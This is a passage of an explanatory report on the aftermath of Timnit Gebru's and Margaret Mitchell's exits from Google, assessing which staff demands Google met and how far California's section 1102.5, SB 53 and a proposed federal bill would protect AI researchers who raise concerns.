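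| Explain the order to withdraw the paper publicly (petition) | Partly met | Dean posted his reasons online, but Google has not named the people who objected |
| Commit to research integrity and clarify the review rules (both) | Partly met | Google promised clearer rules by the end of June, three months after the team's deadline, but no guarantee for research close to its business |
| Remove Kacholia from the reporting line (team) | Met | She lost oversight of the team in February, according to an unnamed source |
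| Keep Bengio as manager (team) | Refused | Croak took over the team |
| Dean and Kacholia apologise to Gebru (team) | Partly met | Dean apologised to staff for how Google handled the exit; there is no known apology from Kacholia |
| Offer Gebru a more senior job (team) | Refused | There is no known offer |
| Stop calling the exit a resignation (team) | Refused | Pichai avoided the word, but Google did not withdraw the claim |
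| Explain the exit and investigate how Google handles complaints (team) | Partly met | Google held an inquiry into the exit but kept the findings private |
| Train leaders in racial literacy (team) | Partly met | Google announced an outside assessment of racial equity, but no known training |
| Promise not to punish Gebru's supporters (team) | Refused | There is no known promise, and Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, for other reasons by its own account |

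Google conceded most on procedure and organisation, and least on demands that would have required it to admit it had wronged Gebru. Fear of a lawsuit could partly explain this, since an apology or an offer to reinstate her might have helped her in court.

Google met only one demand in full, the removal of Kacholia. Fortune (2021) reported this as part of the reorganisation under Croak, in which the researchers also lost Bengio, the manager they had asked to keep. They had warned about reorganisations of this kind in December. Croak, however, told staff that the work needed a manager who could concentrate on it and had been only a small part of Bengio's job.

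### More freedom or more checks

Google described the new review rules at a staff meeting on 19 February, the day of Dean's memo and Mitchell's dismissal. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) is based on a recording of the meeting obtained by Reuters. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said that teams were trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and guide its authors through review, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean conceded that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani to clarify it.

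On a favourable reading, this gave researchers more freedom. They would learn early whether a project might run into trouble, and would be less likely to be surprised as Gebru was six weeks after her paper was approved. Ghahramani told staff that Google had to get comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. Dean had already said in December that "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020).

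The less favourable reading is that Google kept the sensitive-topics review and added a form to it. Johnson's assurance about most papers could hold even if Google vetted every paper on responsible AI. By Dean's count, Google's researchers had published more than 200 such papers in the previous year, out of more than 1,000 projects.

The reported changes also did not limit what reviewers could demand. In his internal email of 8 February about the training-data paper, Carlini wrote that the edits required by the lawyers included changing "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". Google replied that it had no objection to the topic and had corrected inaccurate uses of legal terms. That might justify removing a word like "breach", but not "concerns", which is not a legal term.

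The new rules probably reduced confusion, and perhaps delays, for most Google researchers. They seem to have done less for people who studied the harms of Google's own products, because managers and lawyers still made the final decision on what those researchers could publish.

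## How the case is used in arguments about AI whistleblowers

Many critics concluded from the two exits that protection for AI researchers had to come from outside the company. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Gebru and Mitchell, two senior researchers, raised risks.
2. They lost their jobs for it.
3. Less prominent staff are more exposed.
4. Nothing since then has removed the danger.
5. Therefore AI researchers need legal protection, unions or research institutes that no company controls.

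### Who has made the argument

Within two weeks of Gebru's exit, Sonia Katyal, who co-directs a law and technology centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told VentureBeat that existing law was "totally insufficient" and that she feared companies would hire the most talented researchers and then muzzle them. A year earlier, she had argued in the UCLA Law Review that whistleblowers could help expose biased algorithms, because companies use trade secrecy to keep outsiders from examining them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees some defence against trade secret claims, but Katyal thought it a small tool for such a large problem. Google employees called the law on corporate whistleblowing "wholly insufficient" in their letter of March 2021, as Schweller (2021) reported in *Google Employees Demand Stronger Whistleblower Protections for AI Researchers*.

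At a 2021 conference, Gebru called for stronger whistleblower protection, anti-discrimination law and labour law (Brown, *Ex-Google researcher*). She connected discrimination to AI risk, arguing that people from marginalised groups are often the ones who foresee a system's harms and push hardest against them. She wanted labour law to let researchers organise, as Google employees had done against a military drone programme. When asked in December 2020 whether a union would protect ethics researchers, she said that "some sort of union has to happen". She also founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is independent of the technology companies. In June 2026 she said that research funding had to be separated from corporations and the military (Satyanarayana, *Timnit Gebru*, 2026).

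In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony for a US Senate hearing on 17 September, Mitchell (2024) asked for stronger protection for technology whistleblowers and a government-backed body to receive their reports, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does in finance. She called current protections "virtually meaningless" because most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason and can easily deny that they are retaliating. She did not mention her own dismissal, although it would have been the obvious example, and her account of her career goes from her work at Google to her job at the AI company Hugging Face. She cited the Stochastic Parrots paper as an example of checking for harm in advance but left out the dispute over it.

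Some people who sided with Gebru had doubts about whistleblower law. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran a firm that audits algorithms, supported more protection but told VentureBeat that whistleblowing should be a last resort, after companies had given staff a proper way to dissent. J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who ran a public technology project at Columbia University, asked which workers such a law would cover. She wanted researchers to join forces with Uber drivers, warehouse workers and content moderators, so that no "lone martyr" had to take on a technology company.

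### What the retellings leave out

In August 2026 Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* introduced Gebru as a researcher who "was fired in 2020 for writing a paper" about the costs of large language models and their tendency to promote racism. But the day after her exit, *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers* (Kahn, 2020) had already reported her conditional offer to resign and Google's objection to her email, which Gebru herself initially named as the cause of her exit.

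The short version, that Google removed Gebru for writing a paper, is partly true. Google's order to withdraw the paper led to her exit, but Google did not remove her simply for writing it. By her account, the company would have let the paper appear without its employees' names.

Accounts of Mitchell's exit also leave out details. The Daily Dot wrote that Google fired her "after raising the alarm on ethical issues related to the technology". In the preceding weeks, she had mostly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and of Black women, and Google said it fired her over her handling of company files.

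The second premise therefore needs to be weakened to the claim that the paper was only part of why Gebru lost her job and that retaliation against Mitchell is plausible but unproven.

Supporters could reply that the exact cause matters less than the lesson other researchers drew. Someone who believes Google fired Gebru for a paper will hesitate to write a similar one, whatever the record shows. That is a good point about fear, but it also means the simplified story may itself frighten people more than the facts warrant. Gebru's memoir, also called *Deep Unlearning*, is due in February 2027 and should give her side in more detail.

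### A publishing dispute or a warning

One objection to the precedent is that Gebru was not really a whistleblower. Whistleblowers usually reveal something hidden, but her paper reviewed published research, so blocking it did not keep any secret from the public.

The best reply is that a company able to block a survey of known risks can also block new findings. Carlini's complaint about the lawyers' edits to the training-data paper suggests the danger is real. However, this supports independent control over publication more than it supports whistleblower law. An independent institute would have solved Gebru's problem more directly. Bender, at a university, did not need Google's permission to publish, and the paper relied on almost nothing that only Google's staff could know. An institute would be less useful when the evidence is in a company's unreleased models or private tests, because its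 researchers would never see it.

Another objection is that the two women mixed technical complaints with workplace ones, such as Gebru's email to the women's list and Mitchell's essay. Gebru's argument that marginalised staff notice harms first explains why the same people might raise both kinds. But it doesn't establish which kind Google punished, and a law that protected only warnings about AI might not have helped either woman.

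### Junior staff and other companies

The third premise is easier to accept about how much dismissal harms people than about how likely it is. Mitchell became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, and Gebru started her institute. In September 2026 Gebru also won a Right Livelihood Award, an international prize for work towards a just and peaceful world, ABC News reported in *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI*. A junior engineer would probably have struggled more. Ifeoma Ozoma, a former Pinterest employee who was studying the needs of technology whistleblowers, pointed out to VentureBeat that people pushed out of companies lose their health insurance, and their families may too. She was planning a fund to pay for their care.

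A famous critic can embarrass a company more than an unknown one, which gives the company more reason to act. Gebru told the 2021 conference that "the moment you push a little hard, you're out", and that those who survive may not be touching anything the company cares about. Her claim is difficult to test, because anyone who keeps their job can be said not to have touched anything important, though Carlini, who kept his, is at least an awkward case for it.

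People often compare the two women with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in May 2023 after a decade there. He wanted to speak openly about his fear that AI systems would become smarter than people and take control, and told CNN that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" (Korn, *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*). According to Fortune (2023), Mitchell was upset that he had not spoken out while he had power at Google, especially after Gebru's exit. Others complained online that Gebru and her team had raised concerns from inside the company and lost their positions.

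Hinton's choice gives the argument some support. If one of the most respected researchers in the field preferred to leave before speaking, less secure colleagues may well feel they have to. But he may have left first to avoid embarrassing his employer, or because he would feel freer once he no longer represented it, so his choice is not evidence that Google would have punished him for speaking earlier.

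A single dispute at Google is also weak evidence about other laboratories, and recent advocates of whistleblower law have stronger material from elsewhere. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) begins with Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

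Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As in Mitchell's case, the company fired an employee after she had criticized it, and made a separate accusation against her that outsiders cannot easily check.

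These cases make it hard to dismiss the Google dispute as peculiar to one company. They are weak evidence of how often AI companies retaliate, because employees who raise a risk and keep their jobs rarely make the news. A useful estimate would have to count those employees too.

### The two cases under California law

One way to test the call for new law is to ask whether current laws would have protected Gebru and Mitchell. Two California laws are relevant, but one did not exist in 2020 or 2021, so the answer would not settle what a court would have decided then.

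California's general whistleblower statute is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. According to the text published by FindLaw, it forbids retaliation against an employee who reports information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of a law or regulation. The employee must report to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Testimony to a public body holding an inquiry is also protected. The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which matters for people paid to study ethics.

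California's *SB 53*, which the governor signed in September 2025, goes further by protecting some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The additional protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

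Those employees can report a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate.

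The table applies the current texts to what the two women did.

| Act | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's protection for catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru's paper | Probably unprotected: it described harms, not breaches of law, and was meant for a conference | Unprotected: its harms build up over many incidents |
| Gebru's email to Kacholia | Probably unprotected: Kacholia had authority over her, but a secretive paper review breaks no obvious law | Unprotected: it concerned the review process |
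| Gebru's email to the women's list | Arguable: discrimination is illegal, but she wrote to colleagues | Unprotected: it concerned the workplace |
| Mitchell's essay | Weak: it alleged racism and sexism, but she addressed the public | Unprotected: it concerned Gebru's exit |
| Mitchell's copied files | Unclear: the answer depends on their contents and who received them | Unprotected on what is known of them |

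Gebru's email to the women's list has the best chance of being protected. She would need to show that she reasonably believed she was reporting illegal discrimination, and that a recipient could investigate or correct it. A low share of women among new staff does not by itself prove such discrimination. The section also forbids employers from punishing someone because they think that person may report a breach to the authorities. Her lawyers could point to her call for outside pressure, though she wrote about lawmakers' influence in general and did not threaten to file a complaint.

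Mitchell could have a similar argument if Google believed she was collecting evidence for a regulator. But copying files is not itself a report, and the section does not stop an employer from acting against staff who break trade secret rules. Notes on how managers treated Gebru would hardly be trade secrets, but Google's "confidential business documents" might include trade secrets. If Mitchell's email to Google criticising Gebru's firing reached a manager and alleged discrimination, it might be a better basis for a claim than her public essay.

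If either woman overcame these obstacles, the rules of proof would help her. Under SB 53, an employee first has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that this rule comes from California's existing whistleblower law. The rule makes Mitchell's phrase "virtually meaningless" too strong for California, at least once a report qualifies. In her case, Google would have to prove to that standard that it would have dismissed her over the files even if she had never complained.

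SB 53 would do little for Gebru or Mitchell, even though Gebru's exit helped prompt calls for this sort of law. Their team studied bias and social effects, so its members might not count as employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act also may not cover Google. LawAI wrote that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, though new models may have changed that. The act fits Hinton's fear of losing control of AI much better than it fits a paper about biased text, but it would not have protected a television interview, because it does not cover disclosures to the press or the public.

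LawAI criticizes both laws more broadly. They leave out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for danger. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while New York law protects reports of significant danger to even one person. An employee who correctly foresees a smaller disaster, or a large one spread over several incidents, could lose the additional protection. The civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, which is trivial for a large AI company, although an employee who wins a case can also receive damages and legal fees.

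SB 53 provides part of what Chowdhury and Mitchell wanted. Large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on any investigation, and report to directors every quarter. The act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee can report a suspected breach of that ban under the general statute. Mitchell had asked for something much broader, a way to report "false public information" of any kind.

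### The bill in Congress

A federal bill would extend protection beyond California. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with five senators from both parties. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that it would protect people who report security holes or safety failures in AI to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay, a stronger deterrent than California's penalty. Those routes do not include publishing a paper, so the bill would probably not have protected Gebru's paper.

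Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the responsible committee in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The office argued that severance and confidentiality agreements discourage employees from going to the government. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026. Legisletter's June update lists no action since the Senate sent it there on the day it was introduced, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* also places it at the committee stage.

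### Google in 2026

Recent events at Google test the fourth premise more directly. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. Breese (2026) recounts in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori wrote to her immediate colleagues after returning from maternity leave in August 2025. A senior manager refused her request to discuss the contract at a team meeting. She then posted news articles on internal channels. She says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" for breaking a rule against aggressive language.

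In April 2026 Google signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for any lawful government purpose. More than 600 employees, including Liguori, had petitioned Sundar Pichai against it. She decided to leave and resigned on 20 October. She then spoke publicly despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google, and said she feared a lawsuit more than she had feared being fired.

Wolman's (2026) Hebrew-language *Google Deepens Its Ties With the Military, and Its AI Researchers Leave in Protest* reports that other DeepMind employees resigned that autumn over military uses of AI and that more were preparing to leave. It cites a BBC report that many employees were afraid to voice their concerns because their contracts forbade public criticism. Liguori may be one of the people in these reports, so they should not count as wholly separate evidence. They also come from staff who were unhappy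 enough to leave or talk to journalists, and who may not represent the rest.

In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. That puts departing staff in a better position than Liguori was in when she resigned, and it weakens the claim that nothing has changed.

Liguori's case differs from Gebru's because she objected to how customers might use Google's technology, not to a risk she had found in her research, and because Google did not dismiss her during more than a year of internal protest. But Google restricted what she could post, and she concluded that she could not change the company from within. The November promise covers people who have already left, so it would not have helped Gebru or Mitchell, who still worked at Google when they spoke up.
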